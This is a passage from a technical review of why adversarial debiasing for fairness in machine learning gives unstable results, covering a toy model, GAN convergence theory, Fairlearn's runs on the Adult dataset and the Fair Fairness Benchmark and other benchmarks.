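The runs also scatter in accuracy. Suppose one run at λ = 10 ends with men's average score 7.5 points higher than women's, and another ends with women's 7.5 points higher. Both are equally far from parity, but the second is much farther from the most accurate gap, in which men's average is 20 points higher. Its excess task loss, ½(w − d)², is therefore nearly five times as large. Because equally unfair runs can differ this much in accuracy, the results form a cloud rather than noise along a curve.

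The toy model omits several features of real training. A real predictor has thousands of weights and many possible resting points, and a real adversary's effect on it levels off as the adversary's predictions become confident. The model also doesn't cover Zhang's rule, because the projection would remove the whole task gradient when w is a single number. Its stability also depends on the order of updates. Updating the two numbers in turn instead of together keeps the model stable up to λ = 378, and an oscillation at λ = 10 then halves in 12 steps. The thresholds are therefore specific to this model, although the lag that causes them is common to two-network training.

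### Convergence results for two-network training

Most of the theory comes from work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator corresponds to the adversary. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the Dirac-GAN, which has one parameter per network. Close to its equilibrium, it behaves like the toy model without the pull of accuracy and without κ. With infinitely small steps, the two parameters circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With ordinary simultaneous steps, the distance grows whatever the learning rate. When the networks took turns, the parameters moved in stable cycles.

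Mescheder and colleagues argue that training circles because nothing flattens the discriminator once the generator matches the data. Penalizing the discriminator's slope flattens it, and training then converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. The penalty plays the same role as κ. Adding random noise to the data also works, and the damping is then proportional to the variance of the noise.

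If κ is close to the variance of the scores, strong fairness pressure tends to weaken the damping, because it leads the predictor to give people similar scores. If the standard deviation of the scores falls from 0.32 to 0.1, κ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and an oscillation in the toy model at λ = 10 takes about 1,500 steps to halve instead of 150.

The Dirac-GAN is a bad case. Its circling requires data concentrated on a thin subset of the space, as images are thought to be, and earlier work had proved that training converges locally when the data fill the space. Men's and women's scores overlap on a single line, so an adversary given only the predictor's output is closer to the case that converges. An adversary given a representation with hundreds of numbers may be closer to the Dirac-GAN.

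Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal itself, in the domain adaptation setting that Edwards and Storkey borrowed from. They show that reversing one gradient turns descent on a loss into a game whose path can orbit. Near an equilibrium, each eigenvalue a + ib of the training dynamics describes a rate of decay (a, which is negative) and a speed of rotation (b). If rotation dominates, training is stable only for learning rates below

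−2a/(b² − a²)

For the toy model at λ = 10, this formula gives a limit of 0.116. The exact limit is 0.109, because the formula is an approximation for small steps. The learning rate of 0.1 used above is just below the exact limit. A higher fairness weight speeds up the rotation without adding any decay, so a learning rate that works at the accurate end of the curve may be too high at the fair end.

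The choice of optimizer also matters. In Acuna and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments, plain gradient descent remained stable at higher learning rates than gradient descent with momentum. Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Zhang and colleagues used Adam for both networks in all their experiments.

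Training may not settle even when each player's own problem is well behaved. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a loss has no flat spots except at its minimum, guarantees that gradient descent on a single loss converges. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a smooth two-player game with one equilibrium in which each player's problem satisfies this condition, yet training circles forever from a whole region of starting points. Training does converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Whether a run of such a game settles therefore depends only on the initial weights, which the seed sets. The proof covers infinitely small steps, and Mourrat expects the same result for ordinary steps but has not proved it.

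When gradients are noisy, the final weights may fail to converge even with methods designed to prevent circling, such as extragradient, which takes a trial step before each real one. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026), this can happen even when the objective is as simple as the product of two numbers. The paper proves that modified versions converge, but for a training length chosen in advance, the bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The proof also requires a convex-concave objective, and the objectives used to train neural networks are not convex-concave.

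### A weak adversary and an overtrained one

Even an adversary that doesn't lag can remain too weak, for instance because it is too small. In the toy model, a larger κ keeps the slope low, and doubling κ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the equilibrium gap at λ = 1 from 1.8 points to 3.3. If one seed produces a better adversary than another, the two runs settle at different points even when both converge. This may well happen with very small adversaries. Some examples in the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, use an adversary with only three hidden units, so the initial weights of one unit can matter a lot.

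Some GANs constrain the discriminator's slope instead of penalising it. Mescheder and colleagues prove for the Dirac-GAN that a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step is then not enough for training to converge. The best discriminator's slope jumps from −1 to 1 when the generator crosses the equilibrium, and gradient steps cannot follow that jump. The same reasoning applies to LAFTR's loss when the adversary receives only yes-or-no decisions, because the adversary's best guess for a positive prediction switches from "man" to "woman" as soon as women have the higher rate of positive predictions.

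Training the adversary for longer can remove the signal that the predictor needs. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations. After 4,000 iterations, the gradient that reached the generator had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. They prove that this gradient goes to zero as the discriminator approaches perfection, provided that real and artificial images are almost completely separable. They conclude that the generator's updates are inaccurate when the discriminator is poor and vanishingly small when it is good.

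An adversary that reads the predictor's score can't separate men from women perfectly while their scores overlap, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. A milder version of the problem can still occur when the adversary reads a representation. The Adult dataset lists some people as "Husband" or "Wife", so an adversary may identify their sex with near certainty. When the probability it assigns to a man being male rises from 0.7 to 0.99, his contribution to the reversed gradient falls by a factor of 30, for a given slope of the adversary's logit. The people whose records reveal their sex most clearly may then do the least to make the predictor fairer.

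### Collapse to a single prediction

A run can also collapse, leaving a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to the library's implementation of Zhang's method, explains that a predictor can learn to produce one output, do relatively well with it, and never learn any other. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, a worked example, calls collapse "a real problem" on the Adult dataset and attributes it to a local minimum that favors one class.

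A predictor can make the same decision for everyone without giving everyone the same score. If the adversary is perfect and some feature predicts income, identical scores are not a local minimum of the predictor's objective at any finite λ. When the predictor varies its scores slightly with that feature, the task loss falls in proportion to the variation, while the mutual information between scores and sex rises only with its square. A small enough variation therefore always lowers the objective. A run that ends with identical scores has failed to minimise the objective, perhaps because the adversary was out of date or the network had reached a region with almost no gradient.

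However, a high fairness weight can correctly produce identical decisions. Only about a quarter of the people in the dataset earn above $50,000. Fairness pressure pulls the scores toward 0.25, and eventually none reaches the cut-off of 0.5. The scores may still rank people sensibly, and a lower cut-off would restore some positive predictions. Accuracy and parity gap alone can't distinguish this case from a failed run.

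### Small groups in small batches

Each training step uses a small batch of people, which may include very few from some groups. In the test data of Zhang and colleagues, 590 of 16,281 people (3.6%) are women who earn above $50,000. If the training data have the same share, a batch of 64 contains 2.3 such women on average, and about 9% of batches contain none. An adversary for equal opportunity is trained only on high earners, so those batches give it no information about women.

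Parity is easier to estimate because it uses everyone in the batch, but the estimate is still noisy. A batch of 64 has about 21 women and 43 men. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.32, the gap in average scores has a standard error of 0.08, nearly three times the noise in the table above. Reducing it to 0.03 would take batches of about 500 people. In the toy model, scatter is proportional to noise, so smaller batches increase scatter at every λ. This also fits Beutel and colleagues' finding that results varied less when the adversary's data contained equal numbers of men and women.

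### Scores, decisions and the stopping step

The adversary's gradient depends on scores, while the published measures usually depend on decisions. A small change in scores alters the most decisions when many people are near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and women's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.45. Raising every score by 0.01 gives a positive prediction to another 1.3% of women if the standard deviation is 0.3, and to another 3.6% if it is 0.1. If both groups' scores cluster far below 0.5, hardly anyone crosses the cut-off and the parity gap stays small even when the groups' scores differ.

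Zhang and colleagues' adversary can sharpen the scores into near-decisions, which reduces the mismatch but makes the gradient noisier. With a sharpening factor of 20, a small change to a score of 0.6 moves the sharpened output about a thousandth as much as the same change to a score of 0.5. The gradient therefore depends on the few people in each batch who happen to score close to the cut-off.

The last source of variation is when training stops. In the toy run at λ = 10, the gap is 3.0 points at step 5 and 18.9 at step 10. The stopping point would hardly matter if the run had settled, but when a run oscillates, stopping after a preset number of passes through the data selects an arbitrary point in the oscillation. Celis and Keswani in effect stop when the measures look good, by choosing among saved versions. This avoids the worst moments, but the chosen model reflects a favorable moment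 rather than a stable state.

### Three runs in Fairlearn's documentation

Fairlearn's two pages contain three complete training runs on the Adult dataset, all aimed at demographic parity. Judging by the accuracies, the printed selection rates count predictions of the lower income class, so the table below converts them to the rates of predicting an income above $50,000.

| Run | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Women predicted above | Men predicted above | Parity gap |
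|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 90.6% | 72.3% | 2.1% | 51.5% | 49.4 points |
| Tuned, in the guide | 82.3% | 78.9% | 25.7% | 12.9% | 12.7 points |
| Tuned, in the worked example | 91.1% | 75.4% | 6.8% | 10.2% | 3.3 points |

The first run has a parity gap of 49 points, compared with 17 to 19 points for ordinary classifiers trained on this dataset without debiasing. Fairlearn calls the accuracy "quite good" but notes the large disparity and warns that users may need to keep adjusting the settings.

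The two tuned runs are more informative because their settings are almost identical. Both use seed 123, batches of 128, a predictor with 200 hidden units, and an α that grows with the square root of the step number. One ended with women ahead by 12.7 points and the other with men ahead by 3.3. The pages appear to use different versions of the software, and a minor change in the code can have the same effect as a new seed. The reversed gap in the guide looks like the overshoot in the toy model, although one run can't establish the cause.

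Stopping also differed. Both recipes check the model every 50 steps and stop if the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80%, and the share of people with a given prediction is between 1% and 99%. The last condition is meant to catch collapse. In the worked example, the predictor put 60% of people above $50,000 at step 50, 5% at step 100 and 9% at step 150, where training stopped. Accuracy at step 100 was 79.6%, just below the 80% threshold.

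The guide's final model does not meet the stopping conditions, so its training presumably continued through all ten passes over the data, or about 3,000 steps. Its learning rate fell by 0.5% per step and was below 1% of the starting value after 1,000 steps. The 12.7-point gap is probably just the gap the model had when the steps became too small to change it.

### Penalty methods also vary, but less

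A penalty method has one network and one loss, so there is no adversary to lag behind. In the toy model, the equivalent is to replace u by its best value, w/κ. The gap then follows ordinary gradient descent on

½(w − d)² + (λ/2κ)w²

The equilibrium is the same as before, but there is no spiral. Acuna and colleagues explain that the matrix of second derivatives of a single loss is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. The corresponding matrix for a game need not be symmetric, so it can have complex eigenvalues, which produce rotation. A single loss also makes progress easier to judge, because a falling loss means training is getting closer to its goal. In adversarial debiasing, a high adversary loss can mean either a fair predictor or a failing adversary.

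With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty method diverges in the toy model when λ exceeds 1.9, a much lower threshold than for the two-network version, because the penalty makes the loss very steep. It needs smaller steps, but it still recovers quickly with them. At λ = 10, with a learning rate of 0.001 and the same noise in the measured gap, its scatter is 0.7 points and a disturbance halves in about 7 steps. The two-network version also reaches a scatter of 0.7 points with a learning rate of 0.01, but a disturbance then takes about 140 steps to halve.

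Penalty methods for neural networks also start from random weights, draw random batches, and can end in different local minima. They have the same mismatch between scores and decisions, and a high penalty weight can still push everyone's score below the cut-off. Their instability therefore differs from that of adversarial debiasing only in degree, but the difference was large in a comparison on Adult by Liu and colleagues.

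| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity penalty | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the larger variation in accuracy to the difficulty of optimising adversarial objectives. The average parity gap of 16.3 points is close to that of an ordinary classifier, so the adversary apparently had little effect in many runs. They report only one set of results for each method, so better settings might have narrowed the difference.

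A weak adversary can also give consistently poor results. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to set prices for users of a Slovak social network. The researchers were concerned that an adversary that failed to converge could put a retailer in breach of the law, so they added a direct penalty on the difference between men's and women's average prices. On one of their two datasets, that difference averaged 5.80 over five runs with neither method, 3.41 with the adversary alone, 0.34 with the penalty alone and 0.16 with both. The penalty had an advantage because it targets exactly the quantity measured. But the standard error for the adversary alone was only 0.20, so the price gap was fairly consistent across its runs, and its average was far above the researchers' limit of 0.5.

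## What a benchmark of 45,079 training runs found

Most of the experiments described so far used ten runs or fewer. Han and colleagues, who also ran the ten Adult baselines quoted above, trained 45,079 models for the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB). The training took 14,428 hours of GPU time, or about 19 minutes per model. They posted the benchmark in June 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

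Han and colleagues built the benchmark, FFB, because results from different papers were hard to compare. Five earlier papers reported accuracies on Adult ranging from about 68% to 85%, which Han and colleagues attribute to differences in how researchers prepared and split the data. FFB prepares every dataset the same way and trains all methods with the same code.

### Datasets, methods and training settings

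Ten of FFB's 14 datasets are tables: Adult, COMPAS, a larger census dataset called KDDCensus, a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and five tasks that Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey (ACS). The other four contain face photographs. The benchmark compares seven fairness methods with an unconstrained baseline.

| Method | What it adds to the task loss | Fairness weights tried |
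|---|---|---|
| DiffDP, DiffEopp, DiffEodd (gap penalties) | The difference between groups in average scores, for everyone or by true outcome | 14, from 0.2 to 4 |
| PRemover | An estimate of the mutual information between prediction and group | 15, from 0.05 to 1 |
| HSIC | Another measure of dependence between prediction and group | 15, from 50 to 1,000 |
| AdvDebias | An adversary on the predictor's output | 14, from 0.2 to 4 |
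| LAFTR | An adversary on the representation, and a reconstruction loss | 10, from 0.1 to 5 |

The weights for AdvDebias rise from 0.2 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and then to 4 in steps of 0.5. Han and colleagues show results for the two adversarial methods only on tabular data.

On tabular data, the predictor is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, although the code printed in the paper has three layers of 512, 256 and 64 units. All methods use the Adam optimizer. Batches contain 32 people for COMPAS and the German dataset, 1,024 for Adult and the bank records, and 4,096 for KDDCensus and the ACS tasks.

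Han and colleagues describe the learning rate inconsistently. In one passage it starts at 0.001 and halves every 50 steps, while in another it falls to a tenth every 50 steps. A table of settings lists a starting rate of 0.01, tenfold cuts and 150 steps in total. Training is supposed to stop once the rate is below 0.00001. Halving can't be right, because the rate would take 350 steps to fall that far from 0.001, and the plotted runs last 150.

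The starting learning rate was probably 0.01. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used that rate in most of their settings when they reran the benchmark's code for *Different Horses for Different Courses*. They also give the training length as 150 epochs, or full passes through the data, whereas Han and colleagues say 150 steps. If a step were a single batch, a run on Adult would make the equivalent of only 3.4 passes through the dataset's 45,222 records.

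These details matter most for the adversarial methods. Gradient reversal with Adam diverged for Acuna and colleagues at learning rates above 0.001. A rate of 0.01 is ten times that, although the threshold for Adult may be different.

Han and colleagues recommend their stopping rule because fairness measures stabilize once the learning rate is low. But a low learning rate flattens any run's curve, as probably happened in Fairlearn's guide, and another run might still settle at a different value.

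### Scatter and lack of control

Han and colleagues claim that AdvDebias's runs scatter instead of forming a consistent curve when plotted by accuracy and unfairness. They also claim that the method is hard to control, meaning that a larger fairness weight does not reliably give a fairer model.

Scatter and lack of control are separate problems, and a method can have just one of them. Runs can vary widely at each weight while their average gap still falls steadily as the weight rises. A method whose runs all end at nearly the same point whatever the weight has little scatter, but changing the weight has almost no effect.

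With few runs per weight, random variation between runs can make it look as if the weight doesn't control fairness. In the toy model of the previous section, the average gap falls from 1.8 points at λ = 1 to 1.3 points at λ = 2. But with only one run at each weight, the model trained at λ = 2 would still be the less fair one about a third of the time.

The evidence for scatter is a figure, based on 27,568 runs, that plots accuracy, or a measure of how well the scores rank people, against the parity gap or ABCC. To show all datasets together, Han and colleagues divided each result by the baseline's result on the same dataset, which puts the baseline at 1 on both axes. They describe the AdvDebias points as "scattered randomly" with no consistent trade-off. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, though it did worse on photographs.

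Only a fraction of the 45,079 runs involve AdvDebias. If the runs were spread evenly over methods, weights, datasets and sensitive attributes, AdvDebias would account for roughly 3,000 of them, which is still a lot compared with most studies.

The evidence for lack of control comes from 13,110 runs, for which Han and colleagues plotted the parity gap and ABCC during training and colored each curve by its fairness weight. Larger weights generally gave fairer models for most methods, including HSIC and the parity gap penalty, but AdvDebias was the exception. Its parity gap reached about four times the baseline's at some point in training, while the plots for the other methods stay near or below the baseline.

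Han and colleagues base both claims on how the plots look. They report no statistic for either, such as the spread of runs at one weight or the correlation between weight and gap.

### LAFTR was the steadiest method

LAFTR also trains against an adversary, but its fairness measures were the steadiest of any method during training. Han and colleagues conclude that fairness weights generally work, and they don't list LAFTR as an exception.

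LAFTR's steadiness is surprising, because the theory in the previous section suggested that an adversary on a representation might be harder to train against than one on a single score. But LAFTR's adversary uses a different loss, which caps each person's error at 1, so one confident mistake can't dominate a batch as it can with log loss. The loss also gives both groups equal influence. In addition, the reconstruction loss discourages large changes in the representation. Any of these might explain the steadiness, but the benchmark did not test them separately.

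Alternatively, LAFTR may have been steady because its adversary was too weak to have much effect. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LAFTR's parity gap stayed below the baseline's in the plots.

### Penalty methods were hard to control on text

For the 2024 version, Han and colleagues added Jigsaw, a text dataset for recognizing toxic online comments. They converted each comment into a list of numbers with BERT, a language model, and trained a small network on those numbers. The comparison includes HSIC, PRemover and the parity gap penalty, but no adversarial method.

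During training on tabular and image data, accuracy was steady while fairness measures fluctuated, but on text both fluctuated. Han and colleagues call the text result the opposite trend, but in their caption for the same curves they report a larger standard deviation for fairness than for accuracy.

Changing the fairness weight had no effect on the parity gap or ABCC for any of the three penalty methods. Only the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions changed with the weight, and that ratio can improve while the gap stays the same. If the two rates go from 10% and 5% to 50% and 45%, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the gap is still 5 points. During training, the plotted gaps extend to about 50 points for each penalty method, compared with about 20 for the baseline.

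A method with one network and no adversary can therefore be just as hard to control as AdvDebias was on tabular data.

### Is the instability inherent?

Han and colleagues write that the scatter "suggests an inherent instability in adversarial debiasing methods". In the 2023 version, they listed instability among their main takeaways and added that fairness constraints may be more promising. They kept the passage in the 2024 version but dropped instability from their list of key insights.

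Calling the instability "inherent" to adversarial training is too strong, if only because LAFTR is also adversarial and its results were steady. It is less clear how much we can conclude from the figures about AdvDebias itself.

#### The algorithm and its tuning

Han and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues and four other papers as sources for AdvDebias, but they implemented it with gradient reversal, which they chose for its stability. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence for or against Zhang's projection rule.

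On each dataset, all methods also used the same learning rate, batch size and network. This is a reasonable way to compare penalty methods, which train one network. Adversarial methods have an additional setting, the speed of the adversary relative to the predictor. The printed code gives both networks the same optimizer and learning rate, so FFB tested only one balance between them.

AdvDebias and the gap penalties also used the same 14 fairness weights, but the same weight has a different effect in each. Among the 200 made-up people in the first section, a parity gap of 19 points adds 0.19λ to the loss under a gap penalty. A perfect adversary adds only 0.031λ, about a sixth as much. If the gap halves, the adversary's term falls to about a twelfth of the gap penalty. At the same weight, AdvDebias may therefore have pushed toward parity much less strongly than the gap penalties did. That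 could explain why raising the weight had little effect, but not why the gap sometimes rose far above the baseline's.

#### Division by the baseline's unfairness

Dividing by the baseline's parity gap magnifies noise when the baseline is already nearly fair. The figure with 27,568 runs includes every tabular dataset except COMPAS, and the baseline's gap is close to zero on several of them.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Baseline parity gap, in points | A 1-point gap after division |
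|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.67 ± 0.69 | 0.06 |
| ACS income, sex | 9.10 ± 0.31 | 0.11 |
| ACS employment, sex | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 1.7 |
| ACS public health coverage, race | 0.48 ± 0.32 | 2.1 |
| ACS mobility, race | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 9.1 |

A parity gap of 1 point would be excellent on any of these tasks, but in the figure a model with that gap would look almost perfectly fair on Adult and nine times as unfair as the baseline on ACS mobility.

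The tabular datasets in the figure come with 17 combinations of task and sensitive attribute. In a separate table, Han and colleagues advise against using seven of these because the baseline shows too little unfairness, and they mark another three as having a large standard deviation. The figure still includes the employment, public health coverage and mobility tasks, although they advise against both sensitive attributes for each.

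Dividing by the baseline probably also contributed to the extreme values in the control experiment, where AdvDebias reached about four times the baseline's parity gap but only about the baseline's ABCC. On ACS mobility with race, the baseline's ABCC is 1.15, ten times its parity gap, so dividing by the ABCC magnifies noise much less than dividing by the parity gap.

Combining datasets in one figure can produce a cloud of points even when training is stable. A collapsed classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has a parity gap of zero on every dataset. On ACS mobility, its accuracy would be 76.5%, against 76.8% for the baseline. That is a relative accuracy of 0.996, which would place it near the ideal corner of the plot. On ACS employment, its relative accuracy would be 0.67.

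But these distortions affect all the methods. HSIC's results were divided by the same small numbers and combined across the same datasets, and they still formed a pattern. The distortions can exaggerate the scatter in AdvDebias's results, but they can't explain why those results were more scattered than the other methods'.

Results on Adult alone also point to a real difference. Han and colleagues plotted these training curves without dividing by the baseline. The parity gap of AdvDebias reached about 40 points, and its accuracy sometimes fell to about 60%, below the 75% a classifier would get by predicting "below" for everyone. The plots extend to about 20 points for the baseline and LAFTR, 15 for the parity gap penalty and 4 for HSIC.

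#### Changing data splits

FFB also changed the data split with each seed, which could account for much of the scatter on the German dataset. The baseline's parity gap between the sexes averaged 7.4 points there, with a standard deviation of 4.4. On Adult, the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.69 points even with changing splits, far too small to explain swings of 20 points or more.

### Reddy and colleagues' earlier benchmark

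An older benchmark found much the same thing with a different version of the algorithm. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on Adult and on images of handwritten digits with red or blue backgrounds. They compared four variants of LAFTR with two other adversarial methods, CFair and FFVAE, and trained each model with three seeds. Almost all the models were unstable in some experiments, but LAFTR was more stable than the rest.

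The benchmark's researchers also tested Zhang and colleagues' method, using its developers' released code, but dropped it from the comparison because it was "very unstable" even after an extensive search for better settings. They suspect the cause is applying the adversary directly to the class labels instead of to a representation.

An adversary on the output caused trouble in both benchmarks, although one used gradient reversal with little tuning and the other used Zhang's code with a lot of tuning. LAFTR was comparatively steady in both. The instability therefore more likely comes from the adversary's position or loss than from adversarial training in general. However, Reddy and colleagues published no numbers for the runs they dropped, so it is impossible to tell how unstable the method was in their benchmark or whether it failed in the same way.

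When Reddy and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, these classifiers could often recover more about the sensitive attribute after debiasing than after ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the debiasing methods produce fairer results mainly because their losses balance the groups, not because they remove the sensitive information. If so, LAFTR may depend less on defeating its adversary than its design implies, which may help explain its steadiness.

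The benchmark used only three seeds, and some of its test sets were tiny. In the most unbalanced version of Adult, where the smaller group was people aged 71 to 74, the test set had 208 people, or 52 for each combination of age group and income. Changing one decision can move a group's true positive rate by 1.9 points, so a small difference between two networks can look large.

### Later benchmarks

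Ganesh and colleagues tested whether FFB's conclusions depend on its training settings. For each dataset, they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network, and they used three fairness weights for each method (0.2, 1 and 1.8 for AdvDebias). They criticize FFB for using a single combination of settings and for combining datasets. No method was consistently best on Adult, and the parity gap penalty and PRemover sometimes matched or beat HSIC.

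The adversarial methods did comparatively well in the most extreme combination, with batches of 4,096 people and a learning rate of 0.1. AdvDebias and LAFTR still had good fairness scores, while most methods that had worked in other settings failed to converge. This is consistent with the toy model, where the penalty method diverges at a lower fairness weight than the two-network version, though it seems at odds with Acuna and colleagues' results. Collapsed classifiers could also produce good fairness scores, so the scores alone don't show that training succeeded.

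Ganesh and colleagues also compared the methods using only each one's Pareto front across all settings and seeds. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on the German dataset. Keeping only the best runs hides the variation among runs, so this result is compatible with AdvDebias being unstable.

Their most direct evidence on instability is a measure called ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes among models of similar accuracy.

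| Method | Ambiguity on Adult | Ambiguity on the German dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 17% | 55% |
| HSIC | 28% | 55% |
| Parity gap penalty | 30% | 57% |
| LAFTR | 32% | 59% |
| AdvDebias | 47% | 87% |

AdvDebias had the highest ambiguity on six of ten tasks. On Adult, nearly half of the people would get a different prediction from at least one of the models. Some of this may come from differences in fairness weight rather than chance, but the other methods also had three weights each. Unlike the figures in FFB, ambiguity is not calculated by dividing by a baseline's unfairness.

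Liu and colleagues also found scattered results for adversarial debiasing on Adult, where its parity gaps varied about 11 times as much as those of FFB's baseline. Their own penalty, which compares the groups' distributions of scores, had a parity gap of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.9. Given one person above the income line and one below, it also gave the higher score to the person above the line more often, 91% of the time compared with 83% for adversarial debiasing.

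Other benchmarks are more favorable. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) introduces FairGround, a large collection of fairness datasets, and reports that adversarial debiasing tends to rank well among debiasing methods. Its rank still varied considerably across datasets and seeds, as did those of other methods, and it often had sharp trade-offs between fairness and performance. Its effect on the equalized odds gap depended more on structural features of the dataset, such as the share of binary and integer columns, than on how predictable the sensitive attribute was. Data preparation may therefore matter more than expected. Ganesh and colleagues similarly suspect that FFB's preparation, which turns each category into a separate column, made LAFTR's task harder on most datasets.

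*ABCFair* (2024) includes LAFTR, again with a reconstruction loss, among its five methods that act during training.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) provides the clearest contrary evidence. It compares adversarial debiasing with a method that adjusts an existing model's predictions. It measures fairness as the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

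| Dataset | Ratio for the baseline | Ratio after adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.822 ± 0.010 | 1.003 ± 0.001 |
| Adult | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 1.034 ± 0.023 |
| COMPAS | 0.700 ± 0.003 | 1.000 ± 0.011 |

Adversarial debiasing came very close to parity on average on all three datasets. The reported margins are small, but they are 95% confidence intervals for the average over repeated splits of the data, which are narrower than the spread of individual runs. If there were 100 runs, for instance, the standard deviation would be about five times the margin, or 0.12 on Adult.

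The baseline on Adult is also unusual. Its ratio of exactly zero means it never gave a positive prediction to anyone in one of the groups, unlike the ordinary classifiers in the other studies. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial debiasing is unstable in every setup. They cover only models trained to reach parity, so they don't show whether intermediate fairness weights would have produced a smooth curve.

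## How noisy runs distort trade-off curves and method rankings

Researchers can draw very different trade-off curves from the same runs, depending on how they summarise the runs before plotting. Suppose someone trains a classifier on Adult ten times with the same fairness weight, changing only the seed. The results below are made up but plausible for this dataset.

| Runs | Accuracy | Parity gap | What happened |
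|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.5% | 2 points | Debiasing worked |
| 3 | 85.0% | 17 points | The adversary had almost no effect |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0 points | The classifier collapsed |

### Four ways to draw a curve

Researchers usually plot the mean or median of the runs at each fairness weight. Here the mean accuracy is 81.4% and the mean gap is 5.9 points, but no run came close to that combination. The four working models are both more accurate and fairer than the mean, and the other six have quite different faults. The mean is useful for estimating how well a company would do on average if it retrained its model every month and always used the result, but it is a poor guide to any particular model.

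The median run has 83.5% accuracy and a gap of 2 points, which matches the working runs but does not show that six of the ten runs failed. The median can also shift abruptly. If six runs had collapsed instead of three, the median accuracy would be 75%. And because researchers usually take the medians of accuracy and gap separately, the combined result may not match any model. For example, three runs with accuracies of 75%, 84% and 85% and gaps of 0, 12 and 6 points have a median accuracy of 84% and a median gap of 6 points, but the model with 84% accuracy has a gap of 12.

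The next step is often to drop every weight whose summary point is dominated by another, which leaves a Pareto front. The remaining weights are the ones worth using if a typical run is good enough. However, accuracy always falls as fairness improves along a Pareto front, because any point that broke this pattern would be dominated and removed. The front therefore can't show whether raising the weight makes models fairer.

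The Pareto front of all individual runs, taken without first summarizing them, shows the best compromises found in a given number of attempts. In the example, all three kinds of run are on this front. Together they look like a sensible trade-off curve, with a fair end, an accurate end and a good compromise between them, even though the fairness weight never changed.

On a fixed test set, another run can improve this front but cannot make it worse, so a method whose results vary widely between runs gains most from extra runs. In the toy model described earlier, runs at λ = 10 had an average gap of 6 points. If their gaps are normally distributed, about one run in nine has a gap below 1 point, and a set of ten runs has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one such run.

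**Best accuracy within a fairness limit.** Someone who must keep the parity gap below 5 points, perhaps for legal reasons, wants the most accurate model that meets the limit. In the example, that is a working model with 83.5% accuracy. Choosing it is the same as reading the front of all runs at a single gap, so the result depends on the number of runs just as the front does.

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* that there is no interpretable relationship between the fairness limit and the fairness weight, so users have to try many weights. In one of their experiments on Adult, they doubled each weight until the model met all their limits, which took 12 times as much computation as a method that adjusts the weights during training. Because this kind of search stops at the first run that passes, noise between runs can also make it select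 a weight that usually fails.

Picking a lucky run can be legitimate, because a good network stays good whatever seed produced it, and a bank can use it. But a model that looks fair only on the people in the test set will look worse on new people. Choosing the model on validation data and then measuring it on separate test data avoids crediting it for that kind of luck. The comparison still has to give every method the same number of training runs.

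### What LAFTR's curves average over

To draw LAFTR's trade-off curves on Adult, Madras and colleagues tried fairness weights from 0.1 to 4, took the median of seven runs at each weight, and plotted the Pareto front of the medians. They compared versions of the adversary's loss designed for parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. For parity, they also included an adversary trained with log loss. When the gap on a fairness measure was small, the loss designed for that measure gave the highest accuracy. Elsewhere the improvements were "somewhat uneven", which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

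The medians of seven runs are still uneven, probably because the runs do not repeat the adversarial training. LAFTR has two stages in these experiments. The researchers first train an encoder, the network that computes the representation, against the adversary. They then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary classifier on its output, with no fairness term. The seven runs repeat only this second stage, each with a different seed.

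They trained each encoder for 1,000 passes through the data and saved a version every 50 passes. They trained seven classifiers on each saved version and kept the version with the lowest median sum of error and unfairness on validation data. They then trained seven new classifiers on that version and plotted their median result. This median smooths out random variation from training the classifiers, which involves no adversary, but not from the adversarial training of the encoder, because each point, as described, depends on one encoder.

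This weakens the comparison between losses but doesn't invalidate it. If one loss is better at many weights, the advantage can't come from a single lucky encoder, so it is more convincing than an advantage over a narrow part of the curve.

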